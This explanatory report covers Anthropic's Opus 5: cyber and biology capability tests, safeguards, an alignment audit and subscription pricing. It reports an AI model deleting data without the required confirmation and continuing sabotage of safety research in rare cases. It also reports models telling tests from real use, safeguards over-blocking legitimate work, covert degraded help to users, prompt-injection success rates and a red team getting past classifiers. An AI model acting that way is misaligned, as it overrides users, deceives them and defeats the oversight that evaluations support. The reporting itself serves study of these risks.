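Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The model got better at them anyway as its general ability rose, so Anthropic turned off the safeguards and tested how much it had improved.

| Test | Task | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, finding | Find a flaw that at least crashes the program | 79.4% of targets | 80% | 38.5% |
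| OSS-Fuzz, exploiting | Take control of the program | 4 targets | 13 | 0 |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a working exploit | 131 of 250 attempts | 221 | 22 |
| ExploitBench | Run any code by exploiting a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 99 full exploits | 132 | 2 |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out a multi-stage attack | 33.7% of challenges | 47.0% | 24.4% |

OSS-Fuzz most clearly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Anthropic gave each model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with every known flaw already patched and no hints about where to look. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5, but achieved full control in fewer than a third as many.

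In the Firefox test, the models started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found. They had to choose a promising one and use it to read and copy a secret file. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits what an attack can reach, so the 131 successes don't mean there are 131 ways to break into a real user's computer.

On these tests, Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploitation but far ahead of Opus 4.8, with six times as many Firefox exploits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It ran an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended businesses once they had a foothold inside. Opus 5 completed one of the simulations in eight of ten attempts. The simulated networks contain planted weaknesses,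 such as reused passwords and outdated software, which probably require less original exploit-writing than Anthropic's tests. They also have no defenders who respond to an attack.

The results support keeping exploit generation blocked. They can't by themselves justify allowing source-code searches, since Opus 5 is about as good at finding flaws as the restricted model. Anthropic argues that these searches help programmers more than attackers, because programmers have their own source code and need to fix it, while attackers more often have only the compiled program. The distinction is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code too, but blocking these searches would stop many developers from checking their own work.

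Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. Three outside firms tried to get past them, and two completed none of the test tasks. The third, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours and completed one, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks.

### The evidence on biology

The biology rules depend on a less settled comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. On Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. In one test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will perform, and designs new ones. Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants at both prediction and design. When Anthropic gave the models eight earlier graded attempts to learn from, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos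 5 on most measures.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger biology model, citing a longer trial. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings. One produced 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid the second protein, and the other produced nothing. In both runs, Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work.

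Three runs are weak evidence for a difference in ability, and Anthropic says it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. It also skipped trials with human experts, saying Opus 5 didn't advance the frontier. But the failure is believable because early users reported similar loops of repeated checking. A lab considering Opus 5 for a long project should set intermediate deadlines in case this happens.

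### The alignment audit

Anthropic also called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date", meaning that it behaves most closely to how Anthropic intends. The claim comes from an automated audit before release. Anthropic ran each of about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, twice. In each session, another Claude model played the user, invented or supplied tools, and looked for bad behaviour. Mythos 5 then scored the results on several dozen measures, such as deception, cooperation with misuse and reckless use of tools.

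Opus 5 scored better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, but it was slightly worse than Mythos 5 at obeying explicit constraints. In one session, despite a reminder that deleting data required fresh confirmation from the user, Opus 5 treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs. A business that gives the model access to important data should therefore enforce such limits through software permissions, not just instructions.

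Agents that read web pages or emails also face the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material for the model to follow. On a benchmark built with outside partners, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.6% against Mythos 5.

Anthropic audited its own model, using other Claude models as investigators and judge, so a blind spot they all share could go unnoticed. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. It also acknowledges that the audit barely covered Opus 5 directing other agents, which is how some customers use it.

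The UK AI Security Institute independently examined a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In sessions where sabotage had already begun, Opus 5 actively continued it in 2 of 1,482 cases (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But when asked, Opus 5 correctly distinguished the institute's main test from real use 95% of the time, so the institute couldn't be confident that the model would behave as well outside a test.

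When a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8, the user gets a model with slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic considers this safer overall because Opus 4.8 is also less capable of causing harm.

### Were the false alarms on Fable 5 worth the price?

Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked legitimate work. it-daily reported in July that developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed particularly affected, and that words such as "hook" and "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust, could trigger a block. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable 5 the best model overall. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

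*Claude's Benchmark Problems* says Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a separate log, so independent testers had to search that log to find out which answers came from Fable 5.

Fable 5 was poor value for a researcher whose questions often triggered a block. Suppose a lab sends 1,000 requests the size of the report summary, and the biology classifier blocks half of them before any output. Under the September billing rules, the batch costs $65 with Fable 5 and $30 with Opus 5. The lab therefore pays an extra $35 for 500 Fable 5 answers, or 7 cents per answer, compared with a premium of 3 cents at list prices.

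Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew the blocks would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that everyone else could use the model while it refined the classifier. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the harm from a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic adds that dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

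Researchers whose biology requests were blocked had been getting better answers since Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In early August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The similar figure for Opus 5 concerns cybersecurity. Patients asking about lab results and doctors with clinical questions should have noticed the improvement. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

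Anthropic's reply reasonably defends releasing Fable 5 with broad safeguards, but a drug researcher would still have done better to pay for Opus 5. That option has since narrowed because Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

Anthropic did apologise for another restriction. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with some work on building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the intervention visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Any fallback lowers the quality of the answer somewhat, but users who don't know about it also can't judge the answer or choose another model.

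### Verified access and Mythos

Security professionals can ask Anthropic to relax the cybersecurity rules. When Opus 5 launched, organisations already in the Cyber Verification Program immediately got a version with fewer restrictions. The program then had a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, it now has three:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
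|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

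The new levels start with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so they don't apply to Opus 5. Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients has to apply separately.

The program has also changed who can use Mythos. A US government order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June. Mythos 5 had returned by July, but only approved customers in Project Glasswing could use it. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that businesses on the Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, at ordinary token prices. They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but couldn't give the model their own instructions, which limits what an attacker could do with it. Since October, even an independent researcher with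 a Pro subscription has been able to apply for direct access to newer Mythos models for defensive work.

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August, Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to Opus models, although the first participants had joined an access program it was setting up with the US government. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers approved organisations its most capable models for internal research. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't relax the biology rules.

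### Data retention

Some businesses require zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after responding. Opus 5 is compatible with this, but at launch Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not, because of the 30-day rule described earlier.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule for Fable. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* still lists 30-day data retention as the default, but eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention. Anthropic plans to move these customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

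The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention on every model it covers, including Opus, unless the organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos. A security team with a zero-retention policy should resolve this conflict before applying to the program.

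## Choosing a subscription plan

These were Anthropic's plans on 24 July 2026, the day it released Opus 5:

| Plan | Monthly price | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | No |
| Pro | $20 | Yes | Only with usage credits |
| Max 5x | $100 | Yes, as the default | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Max 20x | $200 | Yes, as the default | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Team Standard | Per seat | Yes | Only with usage credits |
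| Team Premium | Per seat | Yes | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Enterprise | By tokens used | Yes | At token prices |

Sonnet and Haiku came with every plan. Some organisations still had older Enterprise contracts that charged by the seat. Premium seats on those contracts worked like Team Premium, while standard seats could use Fable 5 only if the organisation had turned on usage credits.

### What "default" and "strongest" meant

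In its launch announcement, Anthropic called Opus 5 "the new default model on Claude Max, and the strongest model on Claude Pro", so Pro includes Opus 5 but may not use it by default.

On Max, the apps selected Opus 5 by default, but subscribers could choose Fable 5 from the same menu. Fable 5 had been a standard part of the plan for four days.

Opus 5 was the strongest model covered by Pro's $20 fee. Pro subscribers could also use Fable 5, but they had to pay extra. Anthropic had made Sonnet 5 the Pro default a few weeks before releasing Opus 5, so subscribers who wanted Opus 5 had to select it from the model menu.

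Claude Code has its own model setting, separate from the chat app's default. The `/model` command shows the current model and lets the user change it, so it is worth running before a long job. Fast mode in Claude Code runs on usage credits, so subscribers pay extra for it even if they haven't used any of their plan's allowance.

### How the limits work

Paid plans have a session limit and a weekly limit. Anthropic says a session starts with the user's first message and lasts five hours, after which the session allowance resets. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. Someone who uses up the weekly allowance has to wait for that reset, even if a new session starts sooner. The chat apps and Claude Code share one allowance, so heavy coding leaves less for everything else.

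Anthropic publishes both limits only as multiples of the Pro allowance, not in tokens. Its plan table now lists a weekly limit of five times Pro's for the $100 plan and ten times Pro's for the $200 plan. The $200 plan was called Max 20x until the end of October, but that name referred to session usage. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* listed "20x more usage per session than Pro" and gave no weekly multiple. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports that weekly allowances stayed the same when the name changed, so the $200 plan probably had ten times Pro's weekly limit in July as well.

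If Max 5x had five times Pro's weekly allowance and Max 20x had ten times, there was no bulk discount, because the prices rose in the same proportion. Max 20x, at $200, allowed four times as much use in one sitting as Max 5x, at $100, but only twice as much in a week, so the upgrade suited people who worked in bursts.

#### How fast each model uses the allowance

How quickly a subscriber reaches a limit depends on the length of the conversation, the model, the effort setting and the features in use. Anthropic gives no figures for how fast each model uses up the limits, and its *Claude Fable models on your plan* says only that Fable models use them "faster than other Claude models".

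Token prices are probably the best available guide to how quickly each model uses up the allowance. Suppose Anthropic counts usage in proportion to them, and a week's allowance covers 100 agent sessions on Opus 5. The same allowance would then cover 250 sessions on Sonnet 5 but only 25 on Fable 5, because each Fable 5 session uses twice as much as an Opus 5 session and Fable 5 is limited to half the weekly allowance. The other half would still cover 50 sessions on Opus 5. The real ratios may differ, but a Max subscriber clearly needed a good model for the rest of the allowance.

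Under the 50% rule, Fable usage counts toward the same weekly limit as other models, and the rule doesn't reserve any of that limit for Fable. A subscriber who has already used 80% of the allowance on Opus has 20% left for Fable.

Many habits that lower a token bill make a subscription's usage allowance last longer too. Anthropic also recommends starting a new conversation when one gets long and keeping reference documents in a project. According to a September 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Anthropic caches project documents, and cached text uses less of the allowance each time Claude rereads it.

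#### Temporary changes in Claude Code

Weekly limits in Claude Code were temporarily higher in July. Anthropic raised them by 50% from 13 May to 19 August, without changing the session limit (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). A permanent 25% increase followed on 14 September (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026).

A coding session that took 10% of the weekly limit in July would have taken 15% under the standard limit. If the permanent increase is applied to the standard limit, the same session now takes 12%.

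### How subscribers lost and regained Fable 5

Access to Fable 5 changed repeatedly in the six weeks before Opus 5's release, which helps explain Opus 5's roles on the Max and Pro plans.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to Fable 5 on subscriptions |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches it on all paid plans, for a planned two weeks |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws it after a US export-control order |
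| 1 July | It returns, for up to half of the weekly limit |
| 7 July | Last planned day before it moves to usage credits; Anthropic extends access to 12 July |
| 12 July | The extended period is due to end; Anthropic extends it again |
| 19 July | The promotion ends |
| 20 July | It becomes a permanent part of Max and Team Premium |

*Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the government cited national security when it restricted exports of Fable 5. Subscribers had been able to use the model for about three days of the promised two weeks. It returned with the usage cap and a new safety classifier, which *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) warned might flag harmless requests.

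This time Anthropic offered a week instead of two. Mehta listed what a Pro subscriber would have left afterwards, and the strongest model on the list was Opus 4.8. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said Anthropic planned to put Fable back into the standard plans when "capacity allows", but gave no date.

Users objected, and hours before the cutoff Anthropic extended access to 12 July (Sharma, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*). It later moved the end date to 19 July. Under the permanent arrangement, which began on 20 July, Max and Team Premium subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra charge. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to use credits, and Anthropic gave them an initial $100 in credits.

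#### Why Anthropic kept changing the terms

Anthropic said it widened access to Fable 5 in stages, as more computing capacity became available, because demand had been higher than expected and hard to predict. Sood (2026) reported this explanation in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* and welcomed the new certainty for subscribers.

Willison gave more weight to competition. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription that left out Anthropic's best model when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was now available. He also wondered whether Anthropic would have to scale back training to free enough chips for Fable 5.

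The dates partly support both explanations. The first extension came before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so user complaints are a simpler explanation for it. The permanent decision came about nine days after the release, which fits Willison's account. But competition alone doesn't explain why Pro subscribers were left out, since they could switch to a rival just as easily. Anthropic seems to have given Fable 5 to the customers whose loss would hurt it most and kept rationing it for everyone else.

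Anthropic released Opus 5 four days after this settlement. It gave Pro subscribers a model close to the one they had just lost, and gave Max subscribers a model almost as good as Fable 5 for the part of the week that Fable 5 didn't cover.

### What the $100 credit bought

The agent session priced earlier costs $4.95 on Fable 5, so the $100 credit paid for about 20 such sessions. The credit lasted until 17 September, enough for roughly one session every three days.

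According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, subscribers could spend the credit on any model, even after reaching a plan limit. On Opus 5 it would have covered about 40 of the same sessions. Since Pro already included Opus 5, it made sense to use Opus 5 within the plan and save the credit for tasks on which Opus 5 had failed and for weeks when the allowance ran out.

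The offer had some conditions that were easy to miss:

- Subscribers had to hold a Pro plan or a Team Standard seat on 19 July and claim the credit by 2 August.
- On a Team plan, only an owner could claim it, and the money went into a shared balance.
- Each Team Standard seat earned $100, up to $2,500 for the organisation, so teams with more than 25 such seats got less per person.

Claiming the credit also turned on usage credits for the account. Anthropic charged nothing unless the subscriber later bought more, but anyone who used automatic top-ups had a reason to check that setting before the free credit ran out.

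#### Pro with credits, or Max?

Once the free credit was gone, a Pro subscriber who used Fable 5 regularly could either buy credits or upgrade to Max 5x. Max 5x cost $80 a month more than Pro, and $80 of credits bought 16 Fable 5 sessions. Staying on Pro and buying credits was therefore cheaper for fewer than 16 sessions a month, while Max 5x was cheaper for more than 16, provided that its Fable allowance covered them.

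The same $80 bought 32 sessions with Opus 5. A Pro subscriber who exceeded the limit only in busy weeks could buy a lot of extra work before the more expensive plan made sense.

### When a plan costs less than paying by token

A customer choosing between a subscription and the API can start by dividing the monthly fee by the token cost of a typical task. The result is the number of tasks a month above which the subscription is cheaper. The table shows this number at July's token prices.

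| Type of work | Pro, $20 | Max 5x, $100 | Max 20x, $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report summary on Opus 5 | 667 | 3,334 | 6,667 |
| Agent session on Sonnet 5 | 21 | 102 | 203 |
| Agent session on Opus 5 | 9 | 41 | 81 |
| Agent session on Fable 5 | Not included | 21 | 41 |

Agents reach these numbers quickly. A programmer who runs one Opus 5 session every working day, or about 21 a month, would spend about $52 through the API. Pro would save more than half of that if its limits allowed that much work. But few people summarise 667 reports a month, so a light user who is comfortable with the API would spend less by using it, though they wouldn't have Anthropic's apps.

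Someone with a mixture of tasks can do the same calculation by adding up the tokens of each kind they actually used in a month, applying the formula given earlier, and comparing the result with the subscription fee.

#### Where the published limits are too vague

The table shows how much work makes a plan worthwhile, but neither the table nor Anthropic's published limits show whether the plan allows that much.

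In September 2025, Anthropic estimated that a Pro subscriber could send about 45 messages every five hours, and in December it gave at least 225 and 900 for the two Max plans. The Pro estimate assumed conversations of around 200 sentences and a model that needs relatively little computing. A conversation of that length is close to the size of the report summary, which costs 1.2 cents on Sonnet 5. At that price, a full five-hour session of 45 messages would cost 54 cents through the API, and a subscriber would need 37 full sessions in a month to get $20 worth. The message counts don't show whether the weekly limit allows that many. They also predate Opus 5 and don't cover agents, whose calls can each reread 100,000 tokens.

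A subscriber can get a better answer by measuring:

1. Note the weekly percentage under Settings > Usage.
2. Run a typical agent session and do nothing else with Claude in the meantime.
3. Check the percentage again and subtract.

For the worked Opus 5 session, a subscription can cost less than the API if the session uses less than about 54% of the weekly limit on Pro, 11% on the $100 plan or 5% on the $200 plan. Each threshold is the session's API cost, $2.475, divided by the plan's fee for one week, which is $4.62 on Pro. For example, if the session uses 10% of the weekly limit on Pro, a subscriber can run about 43 such sessions a month for $20, compared with $107 through the API.

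Averaging several sessions is best because their costs vary widely. The result can go out of date, since Anthropic reserves the right to change the limits to manage capacity. For that reason, a business with a fixed amount of work to finish by a deadline may prefer the API, or at least keep some usage credits in reserve.

### The plans now

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed its Max 5x plan to Max and its Max 20x plan to Ultra. On the web, Max still costs $100 a month and Ultra still costs $200, though prices in mobile app stores may differ.

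| | Free | Pro | Max | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session limit | Limited | 1x | 5x | None for verified accounts |
| Weekly limit | Limited | 1x | 5x | 10x |
| Opus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fable | No | Usage credits | Up to half of the weekly limit | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Monthly API credits | None | None | $100 | $200 |

Ultra differs from the old Max 20x mainly in that verified accounts have no five-hour session limit. According to *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026), Anthropic verifies accounts automatically from signs such as payment history, and confirming a phone number at checkout isn't enough. Until an account is verified, it has a temporary limit. After verification, the "Current session" bar disappears from the subscriber's usage page.

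Since the weekly limit hasn't changed, a verified Ultra subscriber can now use up the week's allowance in a day or two. That is useful before a deadline, but someone who spreads their work evenly gains little.

#### Current models and defaults

Opus 5 is no longer the strongest model included in Pro. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists Opus 5's successor as available on every paid plan, and Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. It may not be selected by default, so it's worth checking the model menu. Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, but subscribers can lower the effort setting to conserve their allowance.

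On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off at first. Seven days after its launch, it becomes available to every role that already has a Fable model, and any default set to an older Fable model switches to Fable 5.2. An administrator who doesn't want this has to opt out beforehand.

#### Fable 5.2 on Pro

Pro subscribers pay for Fable 5.2 with usage credits, as they did for Fable 5 after July, but the new model is cheaper. The worked session costs about $2.76, assuming cache writes still cost 1.25 times the input price, so the $80 difference between Pro and Max now buys about 29 Fable sessions instead of 16. More Pro subscribers can therefore use Fable occasionally without upgrading.

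Pro subscribers got a week of access to all Fable models from 9 November rather than another $100, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*, Anthropic's German help page on the launch offers. They could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable and received one "Fable reset", which gives back whatever part of the weekly limit a subscriber has used on Fable. In Anthropic's example, a subscriber who has used 50% of the limit on Fable and 30% on other models goes from 80% back to 30%. Max and Ultra subscribers received one to three resets, depending on how long they had been paying. The trial gave Pro subscribers a cheap way to find out whether Fable did anything for them that Opus couldn't.

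#### API credits on Max and Ultra

Max and Ultra subscribers get their whole fee back as monthly API credits, which Anthropic introduced in October. This can change the comparison between a plan and paying by token. A developer who already spends $100 a month on the API could switch to Max and pay no more in total.

According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the credits pay for programs that call Claude through the API, including agents built with Anthropic's development kit. They don't cover ordinary interactive use of Claude Code, use beyond a plan's limits, or Claude on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. New subscribers have to wait seven days and link an account on Anthropic's developer platform, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle.

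Team plans include monthly API credits of $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 for the whole team. Five premium seats reach that maximum, so a team with more than five gets less credit per seat. The credits are worth nothing to someone who never uses the API, and their choice between Pro and Max still depends on how much of the weekly limit they use and how often they need Fable.

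## Deciding whether to stay on Opus 5 or move to a later model

In July 2026, every kind of token cost half as much on Opus 5 as on Fable 5. Within two months Anthropic had released a Fable model with cheaper cache reads than Opus 5, and then a successor, Opus 5.5, that cost less than Opus 5 on every line of the price list. Opus 5 still costs $5/$25. Customers who stay on it are paying more for an older model, so they need a specific reason to stay. The few good reasons mostly involve safeguards and software that depends on how Opus 5 behaves.

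Some users have already moved to Opus 5.5 without choosing to. The technology blog Digital Matters (2026) reports that the `opus` and `default` model settings in Claude Code now select Opus 5.5 on every major platform except Microsoft Foundry. The blogger Jeroen Vonk (2026) found that his automatic morning scan of AI news had switched to Opus 5.5 although he hadn't changed a setting. Users can keep Opus 5 in Claude Code by selecting it by name.

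### How the half-price relation came apart

Fable 5.1 came first, on 1 September. It kept Fable 5's price of $10/$50, but Anthropic cut cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Cache reads on Opus 5 cost $0.50, so rereading a long conversation on Fable went from twice the cost of Opus 5 to half. A single question with nothing to reread still cost twice as much on Fable.

Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September at $4/$20, 20% below Opus 5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that cache write prices also fell 20%, from $6.25 to $5, and cache read prices fell 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20.

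Fable 5.2 then cut the tier's input and output prices for the first time, to $8/$40, and matched Opus 5.5's $0.20 for cache reads. These were the prices in early December, with the cost of the agent session priced earlier:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Token price | Cache reads | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.01 | About $0.06 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | $2/$10 | $0.10 | $0.79 |
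| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $1.58 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $2.475 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8/$40 | $0.20 | $2.76 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10/$50 | $0.25 | $3.45 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | $10/$50 | $1.00 | $4.95 |

Most of the launch dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The date for Fable 5.2 is inferred from its earliest retirement date, 9 November 2027, because the other recent models have earliest retirement dates exactly a year after their release.

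Haiku 5.5's low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. Above that, every rate is five times higher. The last call of the worked session just exceeds that limit, at about 100,500 tokens. If the agent ran for 80 calls instead of 40, about half would exceed the limit, and the bill would rise from 6 cents to about 50 cents.

Among the new models, Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5 for every kind of token. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for everything except cache reads, which cost the same, so the worked session costs 57% as much on Opus 5.5 as on Fable 5.2. Previously, Opus in Fast mode cost the same as Fable at normal speed. Opus 5.5 in Fast mode still matches Fable 5.2's normal-speed price of $8/$40, but its cache reads double to $0.40, so the session costs $3.16 on the fast Opus and $2.76 on Fable.

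### When Fable costs less than Opus 5

Leaving out cache reads, the worked session costs $1.475 on Opus 5, $2.95 on Fable 5.1 and $2.36 on Fable 5.2. If R is the number of cache reads in millions and everything else stays fixed, the full cost in dollars is:

- Opus 5: 1.475 + 0.50R
- Fable 5.1: 2.95 + 0.25R
- Fable 5.2: 2.36 + 0.20R

Fable 5.1 costs $1.475 more than Opus 5 at the start but saves 25 cents per million reads, so it becomes cheaper above 5.9 million reads. Fable 5.2 costs 88.5 cents more at the start and saves 30 cents per million, so it becomes cheaper above 2.95 million. The worked session has 2 million reads, so Opus 5 costs less than either, though only 28.5 cents less than Fable 5.2.

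An agent that makes more calls reads more from the cache, but it also writes more to the cache and produces more output, and Fable's prices for both are higher. If each call adds as much material as in the worked session, cache reads grow with the square of the number of calls. Fable 5.2 then becomes cheaper than Opus 5 at 59 calls, and Fable 5.1 does at 118. Even with about 8 million cache reads, an 80-call session costs $7.90 on Fable 5.1, compared with $6.95 on Opus 5 and $6.32 on Fable 5.2.

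All of this assumes that the models use the same number of tokens. If Fable 5.2 used 10% fewer tokens of every kind, it would roughly match Opus 5's cost on the 40-call session as well. That is plausible, since Fable 5 used fewer tokens than Opus 5 in two of the three max-effort comparisons in July. But Fable 5.2's token use could also go up at xhigh and max effort, where Anthropic saw it start helper agents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 didn't do on the same tasks.

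Opus 5.5 is cheaper than both Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, however long the session runs. It costs $1.18 less than Fable 5.2 on the worked session, and extra cache reads don't change that difference.

### Where the 40% saving comes from

Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads billed by the token, because its prices are lower and it uses fewer tokens per task.

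A customer can work out the saving from prices alone using an existing Opus 5 bill. Cache reads are 60% cheaper and everything else is 20% cheaper, so the saving is 20% plus 0.4 times the share of the bill spent on cache reads.

| Work on Opus 5 | Share of the bill from cache reads | Saving from lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Report summary, no caching | 0% | 20% |
| Worked agent session | 40% | 36% |
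| The average cost mix in *TraceLab* | 59.5% | 44% |

With the same number of tokens, moving to Opus 5.5 cuts the cost of the worked session from $2.475 to $1.58. A 40% saving would bring it to about $1.49, and to reach that, Opus 5.5 would have to use about 6% fewer tokens. The cost of the report summary falls from 3 cents to 2.4 cents, and a 40% saving would bring it to 1.8 cents. Since 1.6 cents pays for the report as input, the output would have to shrink by 75%.

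The estimate is therefore easy to believe for agents and doubtful for short, uncached requests. According to Vonk, Anthropic said at launch that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If so, lower prices alone would save more than 40% on that work. Anthropic's figure presumably also averages over other kinds of work, but the company doesn't give the proportions.

Opus 5 runs at high effort by default, while Opus 5.5 runs at medium. Digital Matters attributes most of the saving beyond the 20% price cut to this lower default. That seems to underrate the cheaper cache reads, which account for 16 of the 36 percentage points in the worked session. But the lower default probably explains much of the reduction in tokens, and a customer could have saved some of those tokens by turning down the effort on Opus 5.

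#### What independent testers found

Artificial Analysis's tests show how much the effort setting matters. As Digital Matters reports them, Opus 5.5 at max effort led the Intelligence Index with a score of 58, but used about 119,000 tokens per task, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5, and cost more to run. That is 63% more tokens. At prices 20% lower, they would cost about 30% more, before any difference in caching. (Opus 5's score of 61 in July came from an earlier set of tests and isn't comparable.)

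At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched Opus 5's score at max effort for a little over a fifth of the cost. This is the more useful result for most customers, but max is Opus 5's most expensive setting, so someone who already ran it at high effort should expect a smaller saving. On AA-Briefcase in July, Opus 5 cost 59% as much at high effort as at max. If the same ratio held on the index, moving from Opus 5's default of high effort to Opus 5.5's default of medium would save a bit over 60%, still well above Anthropic's estimate.

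There are no comparable independent cost figures for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, so this report estimates their costs from list prices and an assumption about token use. In July, measured costs differed greatly from estimates based on token prices, so a team considering Fable 5.2 should measure its own costs.

### What the later models do better

Anthropic published these scores with Fable 5.2. Most are for each model's highest effort setting, with safeguards on. The Opus 5 scores come from Zapier's July result and Anthropic's run of Terminal-Bench-Science.

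| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0, coding | — | 45.5% | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2, coding | — | 62.3% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench, business processes | 26.0% | 42.5% | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, research | 29.0% | 58.7% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1, computer use | — | 87.2% | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, office projects | — | 1,800 | 1,669 | 1,785 |
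| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | — | 21.3% | 17.9% | 41.3% |

Opus 5.5 doubled Opus 5's score on the research test, a difference far larger than the standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model. Its gain on AutomationBench is also large. Other tests have changed version since July, so their old Opus 5 scores don't belong in the table.

In one launch example of ordinary programming, Anthropic asked Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to cut the loading time of every page in a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given, an area where the company's audit of Opus 5 had found a weakness.

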